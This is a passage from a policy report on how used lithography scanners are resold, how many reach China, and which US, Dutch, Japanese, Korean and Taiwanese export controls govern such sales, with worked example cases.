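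Installers then reassemble the modules, level the machine and align its light source, lens and stages. They restore the software, replace parts that are worn or broke in transit, and repeat the measurements taken before the move. The scanner also has to work with the adjacent machine that coats and develops the wafers.

Requalification proves that the scanner can make chips. The buyer prints test patterns, measures them and adjusts the machine until resolution, focus and overlay stay within limits over many wafers. If the fab already has other scanners, its engineers match the used one to them. The buyer then runs its first product wafers. The acceptance test results are the strongest evidence a resale leaves, because they show that a particular machine worked in a particular building on a particular date.

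A company hiding a fab would not share those results, but its installers would know about the work. Whether an inspector could learn about it from them depends largely on who they are.

### What the vendor controls

Vendors have some control over used machines even when they are not a party to the sale, partly through software licences. No lithography vendor's licence terms for used scanners are publicly available, but those of another equipment maker, ESI, show how such licensing can work. Under ESI's *System Relocation & Transfer Policy* for its laser tools, the software licence does not pass automatically to the next owner. The buyer must submit a transfer agreement and may have to pay a fee before ESI recognises it as the valid owner and offers support, upgrades or other services.

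A rule like this gives a vendor a reason to keep an up-to-date register of owners. If lithography vendors have similar terms, they may know about many resales they took no part in. But the register would be incomplete, because a buyer who doesn't want support has little reason to apply.

Some sellers leave the software problem to the buyer. Infineon offers a used deposition system, which lays down thin films, "without Software". A scanner buyer would probably have to get the software from the vendor or from an independent engineer with a usable copy.

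Vendors can also insist on inspecting and recertifying a used scanner, at the owner's expense, before they agree to service it. They employ most of the engineers who know the machines well, and they make or order many of the parts. Their control over parts and expertise grows as machines age. ASML says it has had to reverse-engineer some PAS 5500 components to keep the machines running, because suppliers stop supporting old electronics and experienced engineers retire.

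A buyer can work around the vendor, because third parties sell parts from dismantled scanners and independent firms employ former vendor engineers. A small fab making sensors on a 25-year-old machine may never need to call ASML. An immersion scanner is harder to maintain without the vendor's help, particularly at the overlay that a 7 nm chip needs. A buyer who wanted to hide such a scanner would probably accept more breakdowns and worse yields to keep the vendor away, so vendor records will tend to miss the buyers it matters most to trace.

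### How many used scanners the vendors sell

The best public figures on used scanners come from the vendors' own sales. ASML (2026) reports selling 38 used lithography systems in 2024 and 27 in 2025, compared with 380 and 300 new ones. Of the 27 used systems, it sold 13 in the first half of the year, 6 in the third quarter and 8 in the fourth.

ASML's sales totals include used machines. *Financial performance*, part of its 2025 annual report, gives total lithography sales of 418 systems in 2024 and 327 in 2025, and each total is the sum of new and used systems. The 2024 total is also the sum of 44 EUV and 374 DUV machines, so the 374 DUV machines that Fedasiuk and Torres count for that year include used ones. If all 38 used machines sold that year were DUV, as ASML's refurbished systems had been until late 2023, only 336 of the 374 were new. Someone who estimated the world's stock by adding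 up yearly DUV sales would then count about one machine in ten twice.

ASML does not break down its used sales by model. By Powers's figures, only 5 to 10 of the systems ASML refurbishes in a typical year would be from the newer TWINSCAN line. These can include immersion scanners, because ASML's refurbished range now covers early XT and NXT models, but ASML probably refurbishes fewer than ten immersion scanners a year.

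Nikon reports new and refurbished semiconductor lithography systems separately. It sold 18 new and 10 refurbished systems in the year to March 2025, then 22 new and 5 refurbished in the year to March 2026. More than a third of the systems it sold in the earlier year were refurbished, a far larger share than at ASML, though the numbers are small enough that a few orders could change the share a lot. Canon also sells used equipment but does not seem to publish a comparable split.

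The vendors' sales are only part of the trade. If each of ASML's 5,000 or more working machines changed owners once every 10 to 15 years, there would be about 330 to 500 resales a year. That is an upper limit, because many owners keep a scanner for its whole life, but even a quarter of that number would be more than twice as many as ASML handles.

### What the MIT study found

Namdar and Saénz tried to look at the rest of the trade. Their US government-sponsored study asked whether used equipment could help in a chip shortage. They interviewed seven senior executives and collected listings from nine websites, covering 2010 to March 2024. The sample contains 7,927 listings for six kinds of equipment, including 177 for lithography tools.

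Only 36 of those 177 listings gave a location. Of those 36 machines, about 69 percent were in East Asia and the Pacific and 8 percent were in the United States, but the other 141 may be distributed differently. Namdar and Saénz take the missing locations as a sign of the secrecy other researchers have found in this market, where traders gain by keeping prices and sources to themselves.

The study also reports that manufacturers sometimes give identical items different product numbers, and that descriptions change as equipment passes from one seller to another. ASML's own names add to the confusion, since the XT:1950Hi on Moov's site and the NXT:1950i are different machines. One of Moov's XT:1700Fi pages also shows both 2008 and 2009 as the year of manufacture. A search for a particular scanner could easily miss it or count it twice.

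Missing maintenance histories are the other obstacle to tracing. Sellers and brokers share little about a tool's performance, repairs and modifications. This point and the one about product names come from a 2020 paper by Hickey and Kozlovski, so the study's own data confirm only the secrecy.

These numbers should be treated with caution. One dealer, CSI SEMI, accounts for 135 of the 177 lithography listings, so the sample mostly reflects a single company's stock. The number of listings may also differ from the number of machines, since several brokers may advertise the same scanner and a sold one may stay online. The study's text lists wafer-cleaning equipment among the least common types, but its table has 3,150 such listings, more than for any other type.

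The interviews suggest that most buyers of used equipment are universities, start-ups and research departments, and that large firms such as TSMC and Texas Instruments typically do not buy it for production. This seems to conflict with ASML's account that makers of sensors, radio chips and car parts run used scanners in their factories. The difference may come from the small number of interviews or from the study's wider range of equipment. But if the executives are right about leading chipmakers, a used immersion scanner is more likely to go to a smaller or less familiar company that inspectors would know less about.

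### Estimates of the market's size

Estimates of the market's value cannot replace a count of machines. Namdar and Saénz cite an estimate from 2022 that the used semiconductor equipment market is worth at least $10 billion a year and could approach $50 billion in the coming years. They also report that used sales have historically equalled 5 to 10 percent of new equipment sales, which would be $5 billion to $10 billion on the $100 billion market they cite for 2021.

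Market-research companies give lower figures. QYResearch's *Global Used Semiconductor Equipment Market Insights, Forecast to 2030* puts the market at $3.97 billion in 2023, about two-fifths of the 2022 estimate. DIResearch's *Global Used Semiconductor Equipment and Parts Competitive Landscape Professional Research Report 2025* (2025) gives $5.32 billion for 2025, including parts. *Japanese equipment suppliers bank on used equipment market* (Wang and Wang, about 2003) reported an older estimate of 300 billion yen, then roughly $2.5 billion.

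The estimates differ partly because the firms count different things. Some may include spare parts or repairs by the original manufacturer, while others may cover only sales of complete tools. A machine that a chipmaker sells to a dealer, who then sells it to another fab, may be counted twice. The firms' public summaries do not explain these choices in enough detail to reconcile the figures.

Even an accurate revenue total would not be enough to work out how many scanners were sold. The estimates also cover other types of equipment, and lithography's share of the revenue cannot be converted into a number of machines without prices. The largest segment in QYResearch's estimate is equipment for 200 mm wafers, while immersion scanners use 300 mm wafers. Growth in the total could therefore come entirely from tools that an AI agreement would not need to trace.

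## How used tools reach China, and how many

The evidence on how used tools reach China comes from dealers' accounts of a boom, news reports about what South Korean chipmakers did with their old machines, customs totals, and one estimate of how many immersion scanners Chinese companies have imported. Most of this evidence concerns tools that an AI agreement would not need to trace.

### The buying surge of 2020 to 2022

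During the chip shortage that began in 2020, chipmakers wanted more machines than vendors could build. In Nikkei Asia's 2022 article *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment*, industry sources said that prices of used lithography machines had doubled in two years, with demand strongest in China. A salesperson at Mitsubishi HC Capital, a Japanese leasing company, said prices of some used tools had risen fivefold.

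Buyers paid these prices mainly to save time. A used tool was available in about a month, while new ones took up to a year and a half to arrive. One large chipmaker told Nikkei it would have preferred new machines but needed to raise output quickly. The one-month figure probably covers only buying and delivering a tool a dealer already had in stock, since reinstalling and requalifying a scanner can take months more.

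Nikkei's sources were mostly companies that sell used equipment and were doing well in the market they described. The article gives no starting prices or number of machines sold, so we can't calculate sales from the doubling. Tom's Hardware's *Prices of Used Semi Tools Soar as China Ups Investments* repeated the figure as if it applied to all used chipmaking equipment, but Nikkei had reported it only for lithography.

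Chinese chipmakers also bought more new equipment during the boom in used tools, according to data from the industry association SEMI cited in the same Tom's Hardware article. Chinese purchases of new equipment rose 58 percent, from $18.7 billion in 2020 to $29.6 billion in 2021, while world sales rose 44 percent to $102.6 billion.

Most of the shortage was in equipment for 200 mm wafers, which chipmakers use for car and appliance chips. Many of these machines were more than 20 years old, and some sold for as much as they had cost new. Buyers also purchased whole production lines for power chips. Immersion scanners, the machines that matter most to an AI agreement, use larger wafers, so the boom is weak evidence about them. It does show that Japanese leasing companies and dealers had a way to get used tools into China before the United States tightened its export controls in October 2022.

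### The Korean sales freeze

The South Korean memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix were major suppliers to the used market because they replace their equipment often. They traditionally sold old tools in packages to dealers, who then auctioned them. A March 2024 Financial Times report, summarised by the telecoms news site Mobile World Live, cited three used-equipment traders who said both companies had been storing old machines in warehouses since 2022 instead of selling them.

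One source said the companies feared that the machines would end up in China and cause trouble with the US government. Another said some Chinese buyers had been reselling equipment to Russia, which could have brought a US reaction over sanctions. In Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies similarly said South Korea knew that relations with Washington would suffer if Korean tools reached SMIC or YMTC, a Chinese memory maker under US sanctions.

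Accounts differ on whether the freeze applied only to Chinese buyers. Park, in *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China*, described a halt in sales to Chinese buyers. Asia Business Daily described a worldwide halt, and a short Reuters item by Kaur mentions no exception for other buyers. If only sales to Chinese buyers stopped, a dealer in Japan or Singapore could still have bought Korean tools and resold them to China. The amount of equipment in the warehouses fits a worldwide halt better, since a company still selling to everyone except China would have had less reason to store so much.

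Neither company confirmed the freeze. Samsung said it followed US export rules, and SK Hynix declined to comment. Park also notes that the US government had not specifically told companies receiving its chip subsidies whether they could sell used machines. The freeze therefore seems to be a precaution rather than a response to a particular rule, and the companies could end it without telling anyone.

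The size of the stockpile is uncertain. Asia Business Daily refers to "thousands of used machines" but values them only at more than "millions of dollars", which would be very little for thousands of chipmaking tools. The accounts don't list the types of machine. Both companies use immersion scanners to make memory chips, so the warehouses may hold some that are no longer good enough for their newest lines.

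### Where the Korean tools went

The first sign of renewed sales came in April 2026. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Selling 100+ Tools from Xi’an and Korea* (2026), citing two Korean news outlets, described a public tender for about 123 idle machines. Most were for the 90 to 65 nm chip generations, and they included deposition, etching, heat treatment, cleaning and inspection tools. TrendForce does not mention lithography, though its list may be incomplete.

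Of these machines, 86 were at Samsung's memory plant in Xi'an, China, which was switching to a newer generation of chips. A Chinese company could buy them without importing anything, so if the lot had included a scanner, the scanner could have passed from a Korean owner to a Chinese one without appearing in any customs record. The other 37 machines were in South Korea. Only these are likely to have come from the warehouses that the traders described, if those warehouses were also in South Korea.

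The Korean companies now keep some of the tools they used to sell. 김 (2026), in *[테크 차이나] “신규도 중고도 없다”…中 반도체 장비업계, 공급난이 기회*, an August article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, reported that Samsung and SK Hynix were increasingly reusing old equipment for mature chips and advanced packaging. The AI boom had pushed delivery times for new equipment past a year, which made old machines more valuable to their owners. Chinese chipmakers had relied on used tools to make up for restrictions on foreign supply, and they now faced a shortage of those too, as well as competition from new chip plants in India and Vietnam.

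In November 2026, Samsung reportedly agreed to a larger sale of about 300 tools to DB Group, a South Korean group whose chipmaking company, DB HiTek, was short of capacity (Wang 2026, *Samsung reportedly sells 300 chipmaking tools to DB Group*). The tools came from S7, a Samsung plant for 200 mm wafers that had closed. Eastmoney's Chinese report of the deal, *三星出售8英寸晶圆代工厂半导体设备* (2026), dates the closure to September to October 2026. The machines had been working until that autumn, so they were not part of the older stockpile. They also appear to be staying in South Korea, and none should be an immersion scanner because the plant used 200 mm wafers.

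Samsung plans to close its two other 200 mm plants by the end of 2030, according to Eastmoney, so there will be more such sales. The 2026 deals account for at most 123 machines from a stockpile that may have held thousands. The rest may be back in use, dismantled for parts, sold privately or still in storage.

### Used tools from other countries

Trade statistics for 2025 and 2026 can't show how many used Japanese, Taiwanese, European and American tools reach China, because customs codes generally don't separate used equipment from new. *China Loads Up On US Chip Tools Via Southeast Asia*, a repost of a Nikkei Asia analysis, gives import totals that don't make this distinction. China's imports of chipmaking equipment from Singapore reached $5.7 billion in 2025, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third to about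 $2 billion.

Those totals could include used American machines that reached China through Singapore. But American toolmakers have factories in Singapore and Malaysia, and new equipment made there would look the same in the data. Korean figures have a similar weakness. In a separate report, TrendForce put South Korea's exports of chipmaking equipment to China at $1.4 billion in 2024, up 42 percent. An industry expert said about half went to Chinese memory companies and the rest to the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix.

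Public auctions show more directly who buys used tools, but they cover only a small part of the trade. In May 2026, the Korean dealer SurplusGLOBAL (2026) said its first online auction drew more than 40 buyers from countries including China, Singapore, Malaysia and the United States. The tools were for packaging and testing chips, not for printing them, and the company did not name the winners. It hoped to sell $20 million of equipment through such auctions in 2026, about half a percent of QYResearch's estimate of the whole used market.

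Some used machines also reach buyers as parts. SurplusGLOBAL planned to dismantle 200 to 300 tools for parts in one year, according to SEMI. The Financial Times has reported that Chinese fabs improve their immersion scanners with parts from unofficial channels.

### The rush for new scanners

China has spent much more on new chipmaking equipment than the world spends on used equipment. The US House Select Committee on the CCP obtained sales data from five leading toolmakers, including ASML. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with these companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. That was seven to ten times market-research estimates of global spending on used chipmaking equipment. The comparison is rough because used machines are cheaper and the $38 billion includes services.

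China's lithography purchases jumped in 2023, before new Dutch export restrictions took full effect. The South China Morning Post's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* reported that Chinese imports of lithography machines from the Netherlands reached $1.3 billion in September 2023, almost 20 times their value a year earlier. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 8 percent in the first quarter to 46 percent in the third. Jan-Peter Kleinhans, a German technology analyst, pointed out that some of these machines may have been ordered several quarters earlier. The imports therefore do not prove that every buyer was rushing to beat the restrictions.

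The rush affects the used market in two ways. A chipmaker that can buy a new immersion scanner with a warranty and vendor support has less reason to look for an old one. The machines that arrived from 2023 to 2025 will also become used tools, and most of them are already in China.

### The CTS estimate of China's immersion scanners

The most detailed count of those machines comes from the Centre for Technology and Statecraft (CTS), a think tank. CTS counted 343 ASML immersion scanners imported by Chinese-owned chipmakers between 2012 and the first quarter of 2026. About 270 were from the NXT:1980 series, 28 were more advanced and about 45 were older.

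CTS estimates that about 90 of the NXT:1980 machines arrived in 2024 and 89 in 2025, at a total cost of more than $13 billion, or at least $73 million each on average. By that estimate, roughly two-thirds of all the NXT:1980 machines that Chinese companies have imported arrived in those two years.

The 343 figure counts arrivals. Lianhe Zaobao reports that CTS did not subtract scanners that had been retired or sent abroad again, and that it left out foreign companies' plants in China. Chinese-owned fabs could therefore have fewer than 343 working scanners, while the total number in China could be higher.

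Tom's Hardware found the total plausible but questioned some of the details. Its main objection was that nobody can work out the yearly figures from ASML's published accounts, which give worldwide sales of immersion scanners and China's share of revenue, but not the number of immersion scanners sold to China. The accounts do allow a rough check. They show that ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024 and 131 in 2025, so CTS's figures would put China's share at 70 percent in 2024 and 68 percent in 2025.

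Those shares are high but possible. Using the toolmakers' own information, the House committee found that ASML sold most of its immersion systems to China in 2024. That supports CTS's general picture for that year but does not confirm the exact number. The finding is the strongest independent evidence because the committee did not have to estimate from public accounts. But the committee, like CTS, wants tighter controls on these machines.

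Tom's Hardware also noted that it is unclear how many of the scanners are working. Reports disagree on which advanced models the estimate includes. Tom's Hardware lists 22 NXT:2050i and six NXT:2000i machines, whereas Lianhe Zaobao describes the same 28 as NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i.

Growth has probably slowed since then. China's share of ASML's system sales fell from 41 percent in 2024 to 14 percent in the second quarter of 2026. In November 2026, @lithos_graphein estimated that 350 advanced lithography tools were operating in China, without giving a source. That figure may be CTS's estimate of 343, rounded, so it should not count as an independent estimate.

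### Whether the estimate includes used scanners

Neither Tom's Hardware nor Lianhe Zaobao explains how CTS built its count, so it's unclear whether the count includes used scanners. If CTS worked from ASML's sales, it would have missed scanners that Chinese companies bought from dealers, leasing firms or other chipmakers. It might have included the few immersion scanners that ASML refurbished and sold itself, because ASML's totals combine new and used machines.

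If CTS worked from Chinese customs records, its count would depend on how it filtered them. A used scanner shipped from South Korea would appear as an import, but CTS would miss it if it counted only shipments from the Netherlands. Both news accounts describe the machines as imports of ASML equipment and compare the totals with ASML's own sales. That suggests CTS counted deliveries from ASML, which would leave out most resold machines.

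The used immersion scanners that dealers have sent to China can be estimated only roughly. If ASML's roughly 1,500 immersion scanners changed owners as often as the earlier upper limit for all its machines assumed, there would be 100 to 150 resales a year. The lower case below assumes that only a quarter of those sales happen and that China buys a fifth of the machines, which is about the share of world chipmaking capacity that Nikkei reported for it in 2022:

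100 to 150 × 1/4 × 1/5 ≈ 5 to 8 scanners a year

The estimate depends heavily on China's share. If Chinese buyers took two-thirds of the used scanners, as they did of the new ones in 2024 and 2025, they would buy about 17 to 25 a year. The Korean freeze, the export restrictions and the age of the machines make the lower estimate more likely. ASML sold many of the machines recently, so their owners are unlikely to have replaced them yet.

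Even five to eight a year would matter under the strict agreement described earlier, which could tolerate losing only about five scanners in total. At that rate, 25 to 40 used machines over five years would add roughly a tenth to CTS's 343. The figures for used machines are guesses based on the size of the market, and evidence from actual sales could easily show they are wrong.

### Resale inside China

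A sale between two companies in China leaves no customs record and would not change CTS's count of imports. But it could move a scanner from a company that makes car chips to one that makes AI chips.

The CTS report warns about this kind of move. According to Lianhe Zaobao's summary, it argues that a scanner sold to a fab that makes older chips could later contribute to advanced ones. The owner could upgrade the production line, move the scanner or its main components to a restricted fab, or send half-finished wafers from one fab to another so that each does part of the work. In that last case the scanner never moves, so an inspector who checked its location would find nothing wrong.

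Failed chip projects are another source of scanners. Wuhan Hongxin, a chipmaking venture usually known as HSMC, pledged an ASML scanner from the NXT:1980 series to a bank as security for a loan before the project collapsed. If a borrower defaults, the lender can try to recover its money by selling the machine, often through a court or an auction house. ASML's records would show the delivery to HSMC, but the lender, the courts or the local government would hold the documents that determined who got the machine next.

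A bankruptcy sale can be easier to trace than a private one because courts and administrators usually list the assets. The list may help an inspector who knows it exists. But a description such as "one lithography machine" would not identify the scanner, and the buyer at auction might be a dealer rather than a fab.

Foreign companies' plants in China could also supply machines, as Samsung's tender in Xi'an shows. Khaleej Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the plants' increasingly uncertain position. In 2025, the United States withdrew a standing permission to bring in American equipment and replaced it with an annual licence for 2026. SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi makes DRAM, a type of memory whose advanced generations need immersion lithography. If SK Hynix sold the plant to a Chinese company, the scanners would change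 owners without leaving the building, and CTS's count would not include them before or after the sale.

### Onward sales and diversion

The claim that Chinese buyers resold tools to Russia rests on one source in the Financial Times report. Mobile World Live's summary of the report gives no number, model or buyer. Russian chipmakers mostly work with older technology, so the machines were probably not immersion scanners. If the claim is true, some tools that entered China have since left, and a count of arrivals will overstate how many are still there.

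Equipment can also be diverted on its way to China. In 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials settled a US government case over shipments to SMIC that went through South Korea. The equipment was new and did not include lithography scanners, which Applied does not make, but the case shows that shipment through third countries is a practical concern for regulators. A manufacturer keeps records of each new tool it ships, which an investigator can compare with its export declarations. A dealer selling one used scanner may have far fewer records, and may have gone out of business by the time an investigator asks for them.

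A buyer can also be a front for another company. The House committee found that Lam Research, another American toolmaker, may have moved some sales in 2023 and 2024 from restricted Chinese companies to newer replacements. Washington restricted the replacements only later, perhaps in December 2024. The committee did not look for illegal activity and did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law. The finding concerns new equipment, but a used scanner could go to a replacement company just as easily.

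To prevent diversion, the committee recommends that exporters sell only to the final user, notify the US government of exports and use technology that tracks a tool's location. The first measure would affect the used trade most, because it would stop a foreign dealer from selling to a Chinese dealer. It would do less about scanners that final users later resell inside China. Location tracking could help there, but someone would have to install it on thousands of machines that left the factory without it.

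The US Congress is also considering the MATCH Act, which would ban sales of immersion scanners to China. If it became law and allies followed it, Chinese chipmakers would have a stronger reason to buy used scanners abroad. Used scanners have so far been a small addition to ASML's deliveries, but they could become the main way for these chipmakers to add more machines.

### What is counted, estimated and unknown

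| Quantity | Figure | Status | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used systems that ASML sold worldwide | 38 in 2024, 27 in 2025 | Counted | No breakdown by country or model |
| Immersion scanners that ASML sold worldwide | 129 in 2024, 131 in 2025 | Counted | May include a few refurbished machines |
| Idle Samsung tools on offer in April 2026 | About 123, of which 86 in China | Reported by TrendForce | Lithography not mentioned, buyers not named |
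| Samsung tools sold to DB Group | About 300 | Reported by Wang | All from a 200 mm plant, so no immersion scanners |
| ASML immersion scanners imported by Chinese-owned fabs | 343 up to early 2026 | Estimated by CTS | Retired and re-exported machines not subtracted |
| Used immersion scanners entering China through dealers | Perhaps 5 to 8 a year, possibly 25 | Rough calculation | Based on assumed resale rates and market shares |
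| Used tools stored by Samsung and SK Hynix | "Thousands", according to Asia Business Daily | Unknown | No list of models, unclear how many remain |
| Scanners resold between Chinese owners | No figure | Unknown | No border crossing, so no customs record |
| Scanners resold from China to Russia | No figure | Unknown | One unnamed source, no models given |

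## Working out which export controls apply to a used tool

The sale of a used scanner can fall under the export controls of several countries or of none. To find out whether a sale needs an export licence (a government's permission to ship a particular item to a particular buyer), and from whom, the seller has to answer six questions. The order matters because the early answers show which countries' laws to check.

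| Question | What the answer decides |
|---|---|
| Where is the tool now? | Whose export law governs the shipment, or whether there is an export at all |
| Where was it made? | Whether the maker's government attached conditions when the tool first left |
| What US parts, software or technology does it contain? | Whether US law follows it abroad |
| Does its specification meet a control threshold? | Whether every sale to China needs a licence, or only some |
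| Who is the buyer? | Whether the buyer is on a list of restricted companies |
| What will the buyer make? | Whether a rule about end use applies, even to a less capable tool |

Suppose a scanner built in the Netherlands is in a fab near Seoul. If its owner sends it to China, the export is from South Korea and must comply with Korean export law. Dutch law governs exports from the Netherlands and gives the Dutch government no general power over what happens to the machine later. The government can make re-export conditional on its consent when it grants the original licence, but a machine that left before it needed a licence has no such condition. Japanese law works in much the same way. US law is different because it can still apply when a machine moves between countries, for as long as the machine exists.

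### Used and new tools under the same rules

None of the main regimes has a separate rule for used lithography tools. The European Union's list of controlled goods covers both new and used goods, according to a general note. The US list describes scanners by wavelength, resolution and overlay, with no exception for age or condition. A fifteen-year-old machine that has been fully written off can therefore still be controlled.

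A refurbished tool can be more tightly controlled than it was when new, because an upgrade may improve its overlay enough to cross a threshold. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute worry more about tools that are controlled too loosely. They argue that regulators pay too much attention to the chip generation a buyer declares, which allows tools that can make near-frontier chips after refurbishment to be exported legally.

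A new immersion scanner is exported from the Netherlands or Japan, where officials know the vendor and have handled similar sales before. But a used one can be shipped from any country with a chip industry, and the exporter may be a dealer who has never applied for a licence.

### How the thresholds sort the models

Most countries' lists of controlled chipmaking equipment start from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports of arms and of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its list covers scanners that can print features of 45 nm or less, calculated with the Rayleigh criterion and a k1 of 0.35. For an immersion scanner with the widest optics, that gives:

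0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

The result is above 45 nm, so by this formula no immersion scanner on the market is on the Wassenaar list. The United States changed k1 to 0.25 in its own list in October 2023, which lowers the result to 36 nm, the smallest possible with a single exposure.

After one constant in the resolution test changed, every immersion scanner met it. US and Dutch officials then used overlay to separate the machines they most wanted to control from the rest. They chose dedicated chuck overlay, which is measured against the same machine's earlier exposures with the wafer on the same holder, rather than matched-machine overlay.

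| Scanner | Resolution at k1 = 0.35 | Resolution at k1 = 0.25 | Overlay on the same holder | Dutch licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and newer immersion models | 50 nm | 36 nm | 1.5 nm or better | Since September 2023 |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | 50 nm | 36 nm | Between 1.5 and 2.4 nm | Since September 2024 |
| Older immersion models, such as the XT:1950Hi | 50 nm | 36 nm | Worse than 2.4 nm | Not for the model as such |
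| Dry ArF models | 73 nm | 52 nm | Does not matter | Not for the model as such |

The overlay limit exempts many of the machines that a verification body would want to trace. For example, the XT:1950Hi on Moov's site has an overlay of 4 nm, which is well outside the limit.

### The United States

The US rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), cover exports from the United States, re-exports between other countries, and in-country transfers, such as a change of user. They apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR", and a scanner can meet that condition in several ways.

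The simplest way for a used tool to fall under US export controls is to be in the United States. Any export of an old ASML scanner from an Idaho memory plant must comply with US export law, wherever ASML built it.

US content can also bring a scanner under the EAR. For shipments to China, the usual threshold is that controlled US parts make up more than 25 percent of the item's value. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan newsletter article by Amuse on X, an EUV machine bound for China during Donald Trump's first term had too little US content for the US government to block it, so US officials persuaded the Dutch government to let the licence lapse.

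In 2023 the United States cut the US-content threshold to zero for machines like the NXT:1980i when they were going to advanced Chinese fabs, unless the exporting country had its own control on them. Because of that exception, licensing for the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i moved from the US government to the Dutch one when the Netherlands extended its control list, a change ASML reported to its shareholders in September 2024.

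The third route is the foreign direct product rule, which the United States extended to chipmaking equipment in December 2024. It can cover a foreign-built machine because the machine contains a chip made with US technology, as virtually every scanner does. The United States exempted exports from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia. The rule hardly affects new scanners, since they ship from exempt countries, but used ones often ship from countries that are not exempt.

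If a scanner is subject to the EAR, whether it needs a US export licence can depend on the buyer and what the buyer makes. The Entity List names companies that need a licence to receive items subject to the EAR, including many items that would otherwise not need one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and YMTC since 2022. A separate rule requires a licence for any item subject to the EAR if the seller knows it will help a Chinese fab make advanced chips, which for processors means roughly the 16 nm generation and finer.

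The Entity List restricts the companies it names, so an unlisted company can buy what its listed sister company cannot. In 2025 the United States issued a rule extending the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but Trump agreed to suspend it for a year in return for Chinese concessions, including on rare earths. The suspension was due to end in November 2026, so a seller has to check whether the rule is back in force.

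The United States also restricts its own citizens, residents and companies, even when the machine is outside US jurisdiction. A US marketplace would need a US licence to arrange the sale of a Japanese scanner to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips, but a broker in Dubai with no US staff would not.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that US controls on chipmaking equipment have had no substantive update since December 2024. The rules are still hard to apply because each has its own equipment list and exceptions. The readings of the three cases below are best guesses, not legal advice.

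### The Netherlands and Japan

Dutch licences apply to exports from the Netherlands to anywhere outside the European Union. They cover a scanner that ASML refurbishes at its Dutch factory and sells outside the bloc, but not one that it refurbishes in Taiwan. Researchers at the American Enterprise Institute criticise how slowly the Netherlands widened its rules after reaching an informal deal with the United States and Japan in January 2023. They argue that the delay gave Chinese firms about two years to stockpile.

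Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, including some immersion scanners, to its export control list in July 2023. Exporters need a permit for every destination, though the procedure is easier for friendly countries. The government can refuse a permit when it knows or suspects that a machine will end up with a restricted user.

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan stops its companies from maintaining machines already in China. ChinaTalk calls this a major gap because US toolmakers such as Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service Chinese fabs that make advanced chips, while ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can. The gap helps buyers of used tools as much as owners of new ones.

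### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea's and Taiwan's export controls matter because both have many immersion scanners to resell, although neither builds them. South Korea belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Taiwan does not, but its list of strategic goods largely follows international lists. A national control list that uses the Wassenaar resolution formula without additions covers no immersion scanners.

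South Korea and Taiwan can still block a sale because of the buyer or the use. South Korea's catch-all rule requires a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they could contribute to weapons. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted companies in June 2025, so exporters now need a Taiwanese licence to sell them any strategic good.

It isn't clear whether South Korea or Taiwan has adopted an overlay threshold like the Dutch one. If neither has, US export controls are the main legal obstacle to a sale from Seoul or Hsinchu.

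### Three sales worked through

Suppose a memory maker in South Korea sells an NXT:1980Di, a scanner ASML built in the Netherlands, to a Chinese company that makes 40 nm chips for cars. The buyer is not on any restricted list. ASML shipped the machine to South Korea in 2016, when the export did not need a Dutch licence.

Dutch export controls don't apply, because nothing is leaving the Netherlands and the original sale came with no licence condition. Japan and Taiwan have no connection with the sale. South Korea's control list probably doesn't include the machine, and making chips for cars would not normally trigger the country's catch-all rule.

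The remaining controls to check are those of the United States. The zero-content rule does not apply, because the buyer doesn't make advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule probably does, since the NXT:1980Di meets the US overlay limit and South Korea is not among the exempt countries. If so, the seller would need a US licence and would probably not get one.

This result is odd because the same Chinese company could order a new NXT:1980 from ASML with only a Dutch licence, which the Dutch government grants or refuses case by case. It would also help to explain the Korean sales freeze. If the Korean company's plant in China sold the scanner, there would be no Korean export either, and US law on in-country transfers would be the only foreign rule that still applied.

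A Japanese leasing company sells a Nikon NSR-S620D, an immersion scanner from about 2010, to a dealer in Singapore. Six months later the dealer sells it to a fab in China.

The leasing company first has to find out whether the machine's overlay puts it on the Japanese list. If it does, the company needs a permit even to ship it to Singapore, and has to name the final user. A dealer buying for stock doesn't have a final user yet. If the machine is not on the list, the company can probably ship it without a permit, unless it knows of a final use that would require one.

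When the dealer resells the scanner, Japan has no general power over the re-export. Singapore's law applies, and its list of strategic goods also draws on the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan have no role.

US jurisdiction depends on details that the dealer may not have. Nikon's machines can use Japanese lasers, so their US content may be small, but they still contain chips made with US technology. If the overlay meets the US limit, the dealer probably needs a US licence, because Singapore is not exempt. If it doesn't, whether the dealer needs a licence depends on who the Chinese buyer is and what it makes. The dealer could check the overlay in the original acceptance test, if a previous owner kept it.

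A Chinese chipmaker goes bankrupt, and a court-appointed administrator auctions its XT:1450 dry scanner within China to a SMIC fab.

No machine crosses a border, so Dutch, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese export laws do not apply. The scanner is also a dry model, and its specifications do not put it on any control list, so the only reason for concern is the buyer.

Under US law, the sale to SMIC is an in-country transfer to a company on the Entity List, which requires a licence if the scanner is subject to the EAR. The US content of a Dutch dry scanner is probably below 25 percent, but since December 2024 a stricter version of the foreign direct product rule has covered a wide range of chipmaking equipment going to certain listed Chinese fabs. The sale might therefore break US law.

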